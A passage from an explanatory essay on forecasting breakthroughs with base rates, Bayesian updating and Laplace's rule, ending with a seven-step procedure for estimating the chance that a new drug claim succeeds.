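But giving a breakthrough a low probability is different from dismissing it. A forecaster who starts at zero will stay there, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. A result that is 100 times as common among successes as among failures should raise a 5 percent estimate to 84 percent. A low probability can also justify action. If a trial costs $10 million and a successful treatment would be worth $1 billion, a 5 percent chance is worth $50 million on average, so the trial is a good investment even though it will probably fail.

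*Reference class of the unclassreferenceable* goes wrong here, because a class with no successes so far does not show that the next member has no chance. Laplace's rule, a standard correction, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. If 50 attempts have all failed, the rule gives the next one a 1 in 52 chance of success, or about 2 percent.

Yudkowsky summed up taw's position as "On average, nothing ever happens for the first time" and pointed out that it would have ruled out the Wright brothers. A commenter replied that it would also have correctly ruled out perpetual motion machines. Until 1903, attempts at both powered flight and perpetual motion had always failed, so the record alone couldn't distinguish them, but other evidence could. Physicists had independent reasons to think perpetual motion was impossible, while birds showed that something heavier than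 air could fly. Human genetics can provide the same kind of evidence as birds did. Before anyone had made a drug to block PCSK9, doctors knew that people could live well without much of this protein because some healthy people are born with a broken copy of its gene.

The critic is therefore right to fault people who quote a base rate and stop there. The "larger population" argument provides only a starting point, and its third premise, that nothing sets the new case apart, gives forecasters a reason to look for evidence that something does.

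### A procedure for judging a new claim

1. **Restate the claim.** Write down what will happen, to whom and by what date. "A cure within ten years" might become "regulators will license this molecule for at least one cancer by 2036". Check whether the evidence comes from a dish, animals or patients.
2. **Choose the groups.** Pick two or three groups of earlier cases, using only what people knew at the time of each announcement, before looking up their success rates.
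3. **Find the range.** For the mouse experiment it is 5 to 20 percent. The lower end is more suitable, because many of the cancer articles in the 19 percent group described drugs that were close to approval.
4. **Adjust for what is special.** Use only evidence whose value someone has measured, and count overlapping evidence once. Industry funding would raise 5 percent to 19, or only to 8 if the true likelihood ratio is at the bottom of its plausible range.
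5. **Allow for the delay.** If half of the successful treatments take longer than ten years, an 8 to 19 percent chance of ever winning a licence becomes a 4 to 10 percent chance of winning one on time.
6. **Say what would change the estimate.** For a cancer drug, a good randomised trial in patients should raise it a great deal, and another success in mice only a little.
7. **Consider the size of the benefit separately.** Multiply the probability by what a success would be worth before deciding whether to pay for the next experiment.
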